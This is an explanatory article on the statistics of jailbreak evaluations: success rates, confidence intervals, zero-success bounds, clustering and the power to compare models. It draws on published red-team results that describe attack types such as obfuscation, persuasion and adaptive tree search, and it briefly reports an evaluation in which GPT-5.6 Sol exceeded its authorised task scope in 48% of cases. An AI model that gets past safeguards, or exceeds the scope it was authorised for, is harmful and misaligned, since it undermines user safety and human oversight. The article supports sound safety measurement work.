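# Base-rate imbalance in jailbreak evaluation: what can be learned from a few successes among thousands of refusals

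## Attempts, refusals, successes and the base rate

A jailbreak is an input written to get past a language model's safeguards and obtain content the model would normally withhold. Developers, research institutes and standards bodies run jailbreak evaluations to measure how often such inputs work. They send a model many adversarial requests, record its responses and count the harmful ones. A well-defended model refuses nearly all the requests, so the evaluation yields thousands of refusals and a handful of successes, a disparity statisticians call class imbalance.

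The imbalance limits what an evaluator can learn. A success rate based on a dozen successes is uncertain, and a few responses can change the result of a comparison between two models. Anyone who wants to predict which attacks will work has very few successful ones to study.

### From request to success rate

MLCommons, a consortium that maintains benchmarks for AI systems, has published an evaluation that documents each step. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) first sent 264 plainly worded harmful requests to eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The requests covered eleven hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and hate, with 24 requests in each. The researchers then rewrote the same requests with known jailbreak techniques and sent the rewritten versions to the same models under the same settings. Each exchange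 consisted of one prompt and one response.

A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, then labels each response. Maple and colleagues used an ensemble of language models. The ensemble gave each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives material help. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either scale made the response a violation, so a response that condemned an act but gave usable instructions for it still counted as one.

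One adversarial request together with one response makes an attempt. An attempt is a success if its response meets the stated criterion for harmful compliance, and the word "refusal" serves as shorthand for every other attempt, including those that end in an evasive or useless answer. The class of refusals can be quite mixed. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, also counted empty responses and requests that the provider had blocked as refusals. The attack success rate (ASR) is then, in its simplest form:

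ASR = number of successes ÷ number of attempts

An ASR alone does not show how much the attack contributed, because a model may answer some harmful requests without one. Maple and colleagues therefore measured each request twice, with and without an attack. Across all models and hazards, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the Resilience Gap. For violent crime the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Three of the larger models also gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues could not determine whether those models had recognised the attacks, misunderstood the rewritten prompts, or produced responses that the judge misclassified.

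The unattacked figures come from small, non-random samples. If each of the eight models answered each of a hazard's 24 requests once, that hazard has 192 unattacked responses, and 1.56% of 192 is three responses. To choose the requests, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 candidate prompts on twelve models, discarded any prompt that drew fewer than two unsafe responses, and ranked the rest by how many models had responded safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 from the top 75 in each hazard. A request that all twelve models refused could not enter the benchmark, so the selection rule partly determines the 11.08%.

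### What the base rate describes

The base rate, also called prevalence, is the share of a stated population that belongs to the positive class. Here the population is all attempts in the evaluation and the positive class is the successes, so the base rate equals the per-attempt ASR. It is unrelated to the "baseline" in the MLCommons benchmark, which refers to requests sent without an attack.

The running example is an invented evaluation in which an evaluator makes 5,000 attempts against one model, and the judge labels 12 of them successes and 4,988 refusals. The base rate is 12 ÷ 5,000, or 0.24%, with about 416 refusals for every success.

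The 0.24% figure depends on the whole evaluation procedure, not just the model. Published results show how much such a figure can change when an evaluator changes one part of the procedure and keeps the same model. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Against one of them, Fable 5, static obfuscation (fixed transformations of the text, such as encodings) succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. One-shot persuasion succeeded in 33 of 7,826, or 0.42%. An adaptive tree search, in which an attacker model revises its prompts in response to the target's answers, succeeded in 393 of 7,826, or 5.02%.

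The judging rule matters as much. For a second model, Opus 4.8, Franco pooled the persuasion and tree-search results and varied the number of judges who had to agree. The success rate was 10.39% when one of five votes was enough and 1.37% when all five were required. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider spread for attacks that translate requests into less common languages. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, while a language model that checked whether the response was specific and convincing counted 4. Many of the disputed responses had only translated the request back into English.

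The success rate also depends on how empty responses are counted. Fable 5 returned nothing to many attacks, and an empty response can never be harmful. When Franco excluded empty responses, the tree-search rate for Fable 5 rose from 5.02% to 9.74%, close to the 10.13% for Opus 4.8 with the same exclusion. Whether Fable 5 is the more robust of the two under this attack depends on whether returning nothing counts as part of the defence, as it presumably does for a user of the deployed model.

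### Repeated attempts at the same request

Evaluators also use different denominators. Nguyen and colleagues define ASR as the share of requests for which at least one of up to K responses is a success. Franco divides by attempts, but an attempt can be either an entire tree search for one request, which can involve many prompts, or a single prompt transformed by static obfuscation. This difference in units explains part of the gap between 5.02% and 0.04%.

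The effect of repetition follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a given request succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, the probability of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and about 98% for 400. The increase comes only from the number of attempts, since the model is equally vulnerable on each one.

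The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that attempts are independent. Adaptive attacks break this assumption because the attacker learns from each refusal, and pooling requests of different difficulty breaks it too. VentureBeat reported that adaptive attacks on an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. Some targets evidently withstood many more attempts than a constant 4.7% success rate would allow.

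The choice of unit can also change the ASR in the running example. Suppose the 5,000 attempts consisted of ten attempts at each of 500 requests. If the 12 successes fell on 12 different requests, the ASR per request would be 2.4%. If they all fell on two requests, it would be 0.4%. The ASR per attempt is 0.24% in both cases.

### Three imbalances

The ratio of 12 successes to 5,000 attempts describes an imbalance within the attacks. Two other ratios that often appear in the same discussions describe different populations.

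One base rate is the share of attacks in a deployed service's ordinary traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran safety classifiers on live traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without letting the classifiers act on what they found. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. This figure is only a rough guide to how common attacks are, because it includes harmless queries flagged by mistake and leaves out attacks the classifiers missed. It does show that anyone looking for attacks in live traffic starts with a very small positive class, even before asking whether any attack worked. If one query in 2,000 were an attack and attacks succeeded at the invented rate of 0.24%, about 1.2 queries in a million would be successful attacks.

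The other ratio is the share of requests that ever succeed when an evaluator tries each one many times. About half the requests can succeed at least once even when successes are rare among individual responses. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, their strictest judge for translated attacks found no success among 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model. When they sampled 100 responses to each of the same requests, again without any jailbreak, that judge counted half of the requests as successes. Some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject, so the 50% may be too high.

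### Three tasks called discrimination

In statistics, discrimination is how well a number separates two groups. Jailbreak researchers use the word, or the measures that go with it, for tasks that involve different pairs of groups.

All 5,000 cases are attacks. Separating the 12 successes (the positive class) from the 4,988 refusals requires a score that ranks the successes higher. The score might come from a classifier that reads the text, or from an activation probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

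Separating attacks from benign requests puts all 5,000 attempts in the positive class, whether or not they worked, and takes the negative class from ordinary use, so both classes have plenty of examples. Cunningham and colleagues built classifiers for a closely related job, which is to catch harmful exchanges while refusing only about one in a thousand conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A detector can be very good at recognising attacks and still be useless for finding successes. If it gives all 5,000 attempts the same high score and harmless questions lower scores, it separates the two groups perfectly but cannot distinguish the 12 attempts that succeeded from the 4,988 that did not.

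When an evaluation compares models or attacks, each case is a whole system. Helm and colleagues tried to identify the most susceptible quarter of 79 models from a small number of test prompts. With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, their method scored 0.94 on AUPRC, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1. A random ranking would score about 0.25, because a quarter of the models are positive by definition. The result is good for deciding which models to defend first, but it doesn't show that the method would find 12 successful attempts among 5,000, where each case is an individual response and a random ranking would score about 0.0024.

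### How rare successes are in 2026 results

Successes are rare in some current evaluations but not in others. The table lists the running example alongside results from 2026. Two rows come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for the company's Astra model. *Path to Astra* reports the share of requests refused in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations but gives no counts. For these rows, the table shows the share not refused, which is probably an upper limit on harmful success because a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer.

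| Evaluation | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Franco: Fable 5, static obfuscation | 17 of 46,956 | 0.04% |
| Franco: Opus 4.8, static obfuscation | 80 of 46,956 | 0.17% |
| Running example (invented) | 12 of 5,000 | 0.24% |
| Franco: Fable 5, persuasion | 33 of 7,826 | 0.42% |
| OpenAI: Astra, cyber jailbreaks | not given | 8.5% |
| Franco: Fable 5.1, tree search | 685 of 7,826 | 8.75% |
| Maple and colleagues: eight open-weight models, all attacks | not given | 18.65% |
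| Maple and colleagues: role-play and template attacks | not given | 35.7% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber jailbreaks | not given | 41% |

Cunningham and colleagues report an even lower figure, one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against their final system. The table excludes it because they count an attack as a vulnerability only if it obtains detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Testers may have obtained single harmful answers many times without meeting that standard.

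The low rates come from tests of strongly defended models that used fixed or one-shot attacks and a strict judge. These rates may be somewhat too low, because Franco's five judges saw only the responses that an automatic scorer had already flagged. Rates are higher when the attacker adapts or the model is open-weight, but strongly defended models can also have higher rates. Persuasion succeeded in 597 of 7,826 attempts against Fable 5.1, the successor of Fable 5, although Franco used a newer attacker model in that round.

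An evaluator can estimate in advance how many successes to expect. In 5,000 attempts, the rate for tree search against Fable 5.1 would give about 440 successes, enough for most ordinary statistical methods, while the rate for static obfuscation against Fable 5 would give about two. The 12 successes in the running example fall between the eight or nine expected at the static rate for Opus 4.8 and the 21 expected at the rate for persuasion against Fable 5.

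## What a small count of successes says about the success rate

The 12 successes in the running example give a success rate of 0.24%. If the evaluator repeated all 5,000 attempts, chance alone would probably produce a different count, perhaps 8 or 15. The size of this variation relative to the rate depends almost entirely on the number of successes.

### Why more refusals add little precision

Suppose that each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p. The number of successes then has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative standard error, which expresses the typical chance error as a share of the rate:

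relative standard error = √((1 − p) ÷ np) ≈ 1 ÷ √k

When successes are rare, the relative standard error of the estimated success rate is about 1/√k, where k is the observed number of successes. This approximates √((1 − p)/(np)), the exact value for n independent attempts with true success rate p, because 1 − p is close to 1 and k estimates np. Twelve successes therefore give a relative standard error of about 29%, and 100 successes give 10%. At a success rate of 0.24%, an evaluator would need about 41,700 attempts to expect 100 successes.

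Twelve successes in 50,000 attempts would give a lower estimated rate than 12 in 5,000, but the same relative error of 29%. Franco's results for Fable 5 show the same effect. The 17 successes from static obfuscation, in nearly 47,000 attempts, have a relative error of about 24%, compared with about 5% for the 393 successes from tree search, in a sixth as many attempts.

### Three intervals for the same count

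A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated evaluations. The share it actually captures is its coverage. The simplest procedure, the Wald interval, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a roughly normal distribution. With p̂ for the observed rate k ÷ n, the interval is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

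The Wilson interval instead calculates a standard error for each candidate rate p, assuming p is the true rate, and keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from the observed rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which 12 or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which 12 or more would.

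| Successes in 5,000 attempts | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.10 to 0.38% | 0.14 to 0.42% | 0.12 to 0.42% |
| 1 | −0.02 to 0.06% | 0.004 to 0.11% | 0.0005 to 0.11% |
| 0 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 0.08% | 0 to 0.07% |

With 12 successes, the three intervals are similar. With one success, the Wald interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is about half that of the others. With no successes, it shrinks to a single point at zero, which wrongly implies that 5,000 refusals prove no attack could ever work. The Wald formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so an evaluation that happens to find too few successes also gets an interval that is too narrow.

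If the true rate is 0.24%, which gives an expected count of 12, the Wald interval covers the true rate about 94% of the time. Most of its misses make the model look safer than it is, because the whole interval lies below the true rate in 4.6% of evaluations and above it in 1.2%. If the expected count is two, coverage falls to about 86%, mainly because 13.5% of evaluations produce no successes.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured interval coverage on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. Their simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so few were as low as the rates in jailbreak evaluations, where the interval covers the true rate less often. They warn about evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, but decline to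 name a size above which the Wald interval is safe. That caution is justified for rare successes, because the interval has the same problem with two successes in 5,000 attempts as it does in a much smaller test.

They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and regard Clopper-Pearson as wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, 12 successes in 5,000 attempts give an interval of 0.14% to 0.42%, the same as Wilson. All three methods give an upper limit of 0.42%, so an evaluator who mainly needs that limit can use any of them.

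### When there are no successes

Many jailbreak data sets are so small that a test can find no successes even when the model has a measurable weakness. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) says they usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts and cites work that used as few as 40. At the running example's rate, a test with 100 independent prompts would find no successes 79% of the time, and one with 500 would find none 30% of the time.

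A result of zero still limits how high the rate can be. The probability of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues gave the same formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and advised using it for more than 30 patients.

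If none of 520 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If none of 5,000 succeeds, the bound is 0.06%. These bounds are one-sided, with all of the 5% error above the interval. A two-sided 95% interval for zero successes in 520 attempts has an upper limit of 0.71%, so evaluators have to state which kind of interval they use.

An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. Suppose an evaluator tests ten hazard categories with 500 attempts each and finds no successes. Each category has an upper bound of 0.6%, so the average of the ten bounds is also 0.6%. But pooling all 5,000 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the average rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies a weakness of the rule of three in that its pessimism compounds when analysts combine risks.

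Bayesian methods can produce an estimate from zero successes, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. For zero in 520, a uniform prior gives an average rate of 0.19% and a 95% upper bound of 0.57%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assuming little, gives 0.10% and 0.37%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to use real prior information instead. In a jailbreak evaluation, that information could be results from an earlier version of the model, although new safeguards or attacks may make them a bad guide.

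### How much evidence a clean result provides

An upper bound limits the range of plausible success rates. A developer may also want to know how much a clean result, meaning a test with no successes, should raise their confidence that a model is safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint, calculates this by comparing two hypotheses. The success rate is p_u under the elevated-risk hypothesis and r × p_u under the acceptable-risk hypothesis, where r is a fixed ratio that Kaur usually sets to 0.5.

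A clean result has probability (1 − p_u)^n if risk is elevated and (1 − r p_u)^n if it is acceptable. Their ratio is the likelihood ratio:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − r p_u)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. With 520 attempts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77. For someone who began with even odds, 520 refusals would lower the probability of elevated risk only from 50% to about 44%. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can move belief within a fixed testing budget. A result with no successes reaches that ceiling for evidence of safety, because no other outcome favours the lower rate as strongly.

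Solving the same formula for n gives the number of attempts that a stated amount of evidence requires. Kaur sets out the results for r = 0.5 in a table of claims. The second row does not depend on r, because it uses only (1 − p_u)^n, the probability that a model with the elevated rate returns a clean result:

| Claim after a clean result | p_u = 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
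| A model with rate p_u passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

When the elevated rate is ten times lower, an evaluator needs about ten times as many attempts to get equally strong evidence against it. If the elevated rate were 0.1%, 5,000 attempts without a success would cut the odds that the model has that rate by a factor of ten. If it were 0.01%, the same result would not even halve the odds, and a model with that rate would produce it 61% of the time. Kaur uses 100,000 independent attempts as an illustrative limit on what an evaluator could run. With an elevated rate below about 0.0014%, the odds would not halve even if all of those attempts failed.

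The required factor depends on the consequences of a mistake. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, Kaur's decision rule requires a factor of 100. Reaching that factor would take 915 attempts if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

### One success compared with none

Kaur then compares a clean result with a test that finds exactly one success. One success multiplies the odds by:

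Λ₁ = (1 ÷ r) × [(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − r p_u)]^(n − 1)

In the example with 520 attempts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one success raises the odds of elevated risk by a factor of 1.54, while a clean result lowers them by a factor of 1.3. The two results are equally strong evidence when p_u is approximately ln(1/r) ÷ [2n(1 − r)], which is 0.13% for 520 attempts and about 0.014% for 5,000. One success is stronger evidence than a clean result when p_u is below that rate, and Kaur describes the clean result as stronger when p_u is above it.

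The claim that a clean result outweighs a failure suggests that the two results point in opposite directions. With 520 attempts, they do so with the clean result as the stronger evidence only when the elevated rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. The upper limit is twice the crossing rate, and beyond it even one success is evidence for the lower rate, a change of direction that Kaur notes. For example, if the elevated rate is 1%, 520 attempts should produce about five successes, so finding only one favours the lower rate by a factor of 6.8, and finding none favours it by a factor of 13.7.

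A reproduced success also shows that the model can produce the harmful output under some attack, provided that the judge labelled it correctly, but no number of refusals can prove that every attack would fail.

Some of these results depend more than others on r, the fixed ratio of the acceptable rate to the elevated rate. The number of attempts needed to lower the odds by a given factor is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − r). If the acceptable rate were zero instead of half the elevated rate, the table's figures for a fall in the odds would only halve, so Kaur's pessimism about very rare successes doesn't depend on comparing one small rate with another. But if the acceptable rate were 90% of the elevated rate, those figures would be five times as large. The weight of a single success depends on r more directly. When both rates are tiny, one success multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ r, which is 2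 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.1. An evaluator who cannot justify a value of r should show the result for several.

The same method works when the count is not zero, as in the running example. Twelve successes in 5,000 are about ten times as probable at a true rate of 0.24% as at 0.12%, and about 40 times as probable at 0.24% as at 0.48%. A dozen successes therefore make a rate half or twice as large look unlikely, but they can't distinguish 0.24% from 0.30%.

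### Choosing the unit and allowing for clusters

All the calculations so far assume independent attempts. An evaluator who sends the same request ten times, or rewrites one template in ten ways, should expect the ten results to resemble one another. If any two attempts within a group of m have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

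design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ = 0, the attempts are independent and the design effect is 1. If ρ = 1, all m attempts in a group have the same outcome, so the design effect is m and the group counts as a single attempt. The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect.

Suppose again that the 5,000 attempts are ten at each of 500 requests. If the 12 successes fall on 12 different requests, they show no sign of clustering, and the relative standard error stays at about 29%. If they fall on two requests, six on each, the variation between requests implies a design effect of about 6 and a ρ of about 0.56. The effective sample size drops to roughly 830, and the relative standard error rises to 71%, the same as for two independent successes.

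Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no successes. If 520 prompts were really 52 templates in ten versions each, and all versions of a template always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 52 independent trials. The upper bound on the success rate would then be 5.6%, not 0.57%. Real correlations are less extreme, but any positive correlation of this kind makes zero successes more likely at a given success rate, so seeing none is weaker evidence that the rate is low.

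*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on mathematics and programming benchmarks. In GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems from templates, ρ was about 0.74 between versions of the same template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten versions of each of ten templates. An interval that ignored the templates had about the same width in both cases, but its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. In SWE-bench Verified, which draws programming tasks from 12 software repositories, ρ was only about 0.04 between tasks from the same repository.

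These numbers do not transfer directly to jailbreaks, where almost every attempt fails, but the gap between 0.74 and 0.04 is a good reason to measure ρ instead of assuming a convenient value. Estimating ρ takes many groups. In SWE-bench samples with only two repositories, Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole repositories, and the intervals covered the true score 53% of the time. Using a ρ estimated from earlier results raised coverage to about 94%. A jailbreak evaluator whose successes all come from two requests has a similar problem and may also need data from earlier tests.

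The correction worked less well for pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 answers is right. On the most concentrated GSM-Symbolic samples, the corrected intervals had only 76% coverage. An ASR that counts a request as broken if any of K attempts succeeds has the same form as pass@16, so the simple design effect may also be unreliable for that kind of ASR.

The Clopper-Pearson interval requires whole numbers of independent trials, so its formula does not apply to an effective sample size of 830. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval alongside one from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial, in which each request has its own success probability. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian version of this model was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage for clustered questions at every sample size.

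For adaptive attacks, the unit should be the whole campaign rather than the single prompt. If an attacker sends a hundred prompts and adjusts each one to the last response, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence against elevated risk. If campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failure lowers the odds of elevated risk by a factor of nine. If they succeed against 85% of acceptable models, one failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The success rate against unsafe models is the same in both cases, so the evaluator cannot use it to tell which kind of campaign was run. Estimating that rate also requires a reference model known to be unsafe.

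### The Claude 2 disclosure

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 is an early example of a developer giving exact counts. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had tested the model on 328 harmful prompts, including known jailbreaks, and had judged its responses to four of them (1.2%) harmful. Kaur calculates a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for this rate.

Kaur also found in the card that Anthropic had sampled five responses to every prompt, so the evaluation produced 1,640 responses, but the four cases are a count of prompts. If each of those four prompts drew at least one harmful response and the others drew none, the rate per response was between 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) and 20 in 1,640 (1.2%). The card mentions that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses, which suggests clustering, but it does not give the total number of harmful responses.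 A reader can estimate how many prompts can break the model, but not how often one of them would produce a harmful answer.

Kaur's preliminary review of nine developer documents from 2023 to 2025 found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the nine gave enough information about the dependence between responses.

### What a report needs to contain

Developers often publish rates as percentages without counts, as OpenAI did for the 8.5% of cyber jailbreak requests that Astra failed to refuse. The Wilson interval around 8.5% would run from 5.4% to 13.2% if the test had 200 independent requests, and from 7.4% to 9.8% if it had 2,000. Exact counts would let a reader tell which interval applies.

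Reporting an interval with a rate helps only partly, because readers can't work out the counts without knowing what the interval represents. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) on requests that violated its policies. If the ± marks a 95% Wald interval, the figures imply about 5,600 independent responses, of which about 70 were harmful. If it marks one standard error, they imply about 1,460 responses, of which about 18 were harmful.

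The number of cases matters even more when the reported rate is zero. OpenAI announced in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had gone beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new evaluation, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation tested whether a model stays within its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It was not a jailbreak test, but the same arithmetic applies. Zero in 50 independent cases would leave an upper bound of 5.8%, and zero in 1,000 would leave 0.3%. Either result would support the claim that Astra did better than its predecessor, but the larger sample would put a much lower limit on how often it still fails.

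Stopping at the first success causes a less visible error. Suppose an evaluator sends independent attempts until one works, then reports 1 ÷ n as the success rate, where n is the number of attempts. At a true rate of 0.24%, the average of such reports would be about 1.45%, roughly six times the true rate, because runs that end early produce very large estimates. Evaluators can correct for a stopping rule that they planned and disclosed. But if they stop work on each request after its first success, every request that works contributes exactly one success, and the data cannot show whether some requests would have worked repeatedly.

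Kaur proposes a reporting template that covers the test's design, its uncertainty and the claim it supports. For a success rate, a sufficient report would include:

- the threat model, the attack procedure, and the criterion and judge that define a success
- the unit of analysis, with exact numbers of successes and trials in that unit
- the number of distinct requests or templates, the attempts made at each, and how the successes were distributed among them
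- the rule that ended the testing
- a confidence interval, or an upper bound if there were no successes, with the method, the confidence level and whether it is one-sided
- a second interval that allows for clustering, if attempts share requests or templates.

For a clean result, Kaur also asks for the likelihood ratio, the assumptions behind it, and evidence of how closely the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. A confidence interval applies only to the kind of attempts tested, however many there are.

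If the 12 successes in the running example had come from two requests, a short summary could suffice: "We made ten attempts at each of 500 requests, a number we fixed in advance. Twelve of the 5,000 attempts succeeded (0.24%; 95% Clopper-Pearson interval 0.12 to 0.42% if attempts are independent). All 12 came from two requests, so the independence assumption is doubtful. At least one attempt succeeded for 2 of the 500 requests (0.4%; interval 0.05 to 1.4%)."

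## Telling two models or two attacks apart

Suppose the evaluator in the running example also makes 5,000 attempts against a second model. Model A, the original, had 12 successes, and model B has 5. B's estimated success rate is 0.10%, less than half of A's 0.24%, but the counts are too small to show that B is safer.

### Twelve successes against five

The evaluator made the same number of attempts against each model. If the two true rates were equal, each of the 17 successes would be as likely to come from A as from B, and the number from A would behave like the number of heads in 17 tosses of a fair coin (a binomial distribution with p = 0.5). The probability of 12 or more heads is 7.2%, and an equally uneven split the other way is just as likely. Together they give the two-sided p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven when the rates are equal:

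p-value = 2 × P(12 or more heads in 17 tosses) ≈ 0.14

Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A split of 13 to 4 would have had a p-value of 0.049, so moving a single success from one model to the other changes whether the difference counts as significant.

A comparison is harder than a single estimate because both counts contribute chance error. If the counts are k_A and k_B, the relative standard error of the ratio of the two rates is about:

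√(1/k_A + 1/k_B)

With 12 successes for A and 5 for B, the relative standard error of the ratio is 53%, compared with 29% for A's rate alone. Most of the error comes from B's smaller count, which would leave an error of 45% even if the evaluator knew A's rate exactly. Extra attempts are therefore more useful on B, the apparently safer model. An exact 95% interval for the ratio of A's rate to B's runs from 0.79 to 8.7, so the results are compatible with A being anywhere from slightly safer than B to almost nine times as vulnerable. The evidence would be weaker if several successes came from the same request.

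### How often a test finds a real difference

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of language-processing research, defines statistical power as, roughly, the probability that a test will detect a true effect. Power depends on the test, the significance threshold, the sample size, and the size and variability of the effect. If the true rates were 0.24% and 0.10%, the coin-toss test would find a significant difference in only about 31% of repeated evaluations.

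Kaur calculated the power of existing benchmarks to detect a drop in the success rate from 1% to 0.5%. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a reduction.

| Prompts per model | Power |
|---|---|
| 250 | 14.9% |
| 400 | 18.7% |
| 520 | 22.6% |
| 2,100 | 59.3% |
| about 3,679 | 80% |

Researchers often aim for 80% power. A two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts per model to reach it. The standard formula for the number of attempts against each model reproduces both figures:

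n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% threshold (1.96 for a two-sided one), and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. When successes are rare and p₂ is half of p₁, the one-sided formula reduces to about 37 ÷ p₁. Detecting a halving from 0.24% would therefore take about 15,400 attempts against each model. At any low starting rate, the evaluator should expect about 37 successes against the weaker model and 18 against the safer one, compared with 17 in total in the running example.

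These calculations rest on assumed rates. Kaur notes that few harm rates for frontier models have been published, and defends the 1% figure as reasonable without claiming it is authoritative. At a starting rate of 8%, four of the eight test suites in Kaur's review have adequate power. Two of the eight don't measure harmful compliance. The 250-prompt suite tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and the 2,100-prompt suite is a multiple-choice test. The power figures therefore describe what a sample of each size could detect, and do not rank the benchmarks by quality.

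A comparison also takes many more attempts than an upper bound on one model's rate. If none succeeds, 299 attempts are enough to put the upper bound at 1%. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes more than ten times as many attempts against each model.

Small benchmarks give imprecise results even when successes are common. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes in 150 prompts, for which the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They also re-examined a claim by Guan and colleagues that OpenAI's o1 model was better than its competitors both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. From a published chart, Beyer and colleagues estimated that o1 responded correctly to about 232 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 222. The p-value was about 0.12, so this comparison alone could not support the claim about harmless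 requests. Beyer and colleagues still consider the conclusion sound, because Guan and colleagues also used larger internal data sets.

### Sending both models the same requests

The test by Beyer and colleagues treated the two models' results as independent samples, although both models had answered the same 250 prompts. A paired comparison takes the shared prompts into account. For each prompt, the evaluator records whether the attack succeeded against both models, neither, only model A or only model B. McNemar's test then uses only the prompts where the outcomes differed. If the two models are equally vulnerable, the attack is as likely to have succeeded against A as against B on each of these prompts, so the coin-toss calculation applies again.

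Suppose that A and B each responded once to the same 5,000 requests. Their totals are still 12 and 5, but the p-value now depends on how many successful requests they have in common:

| Succeeded against both | Only A | Only B | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |

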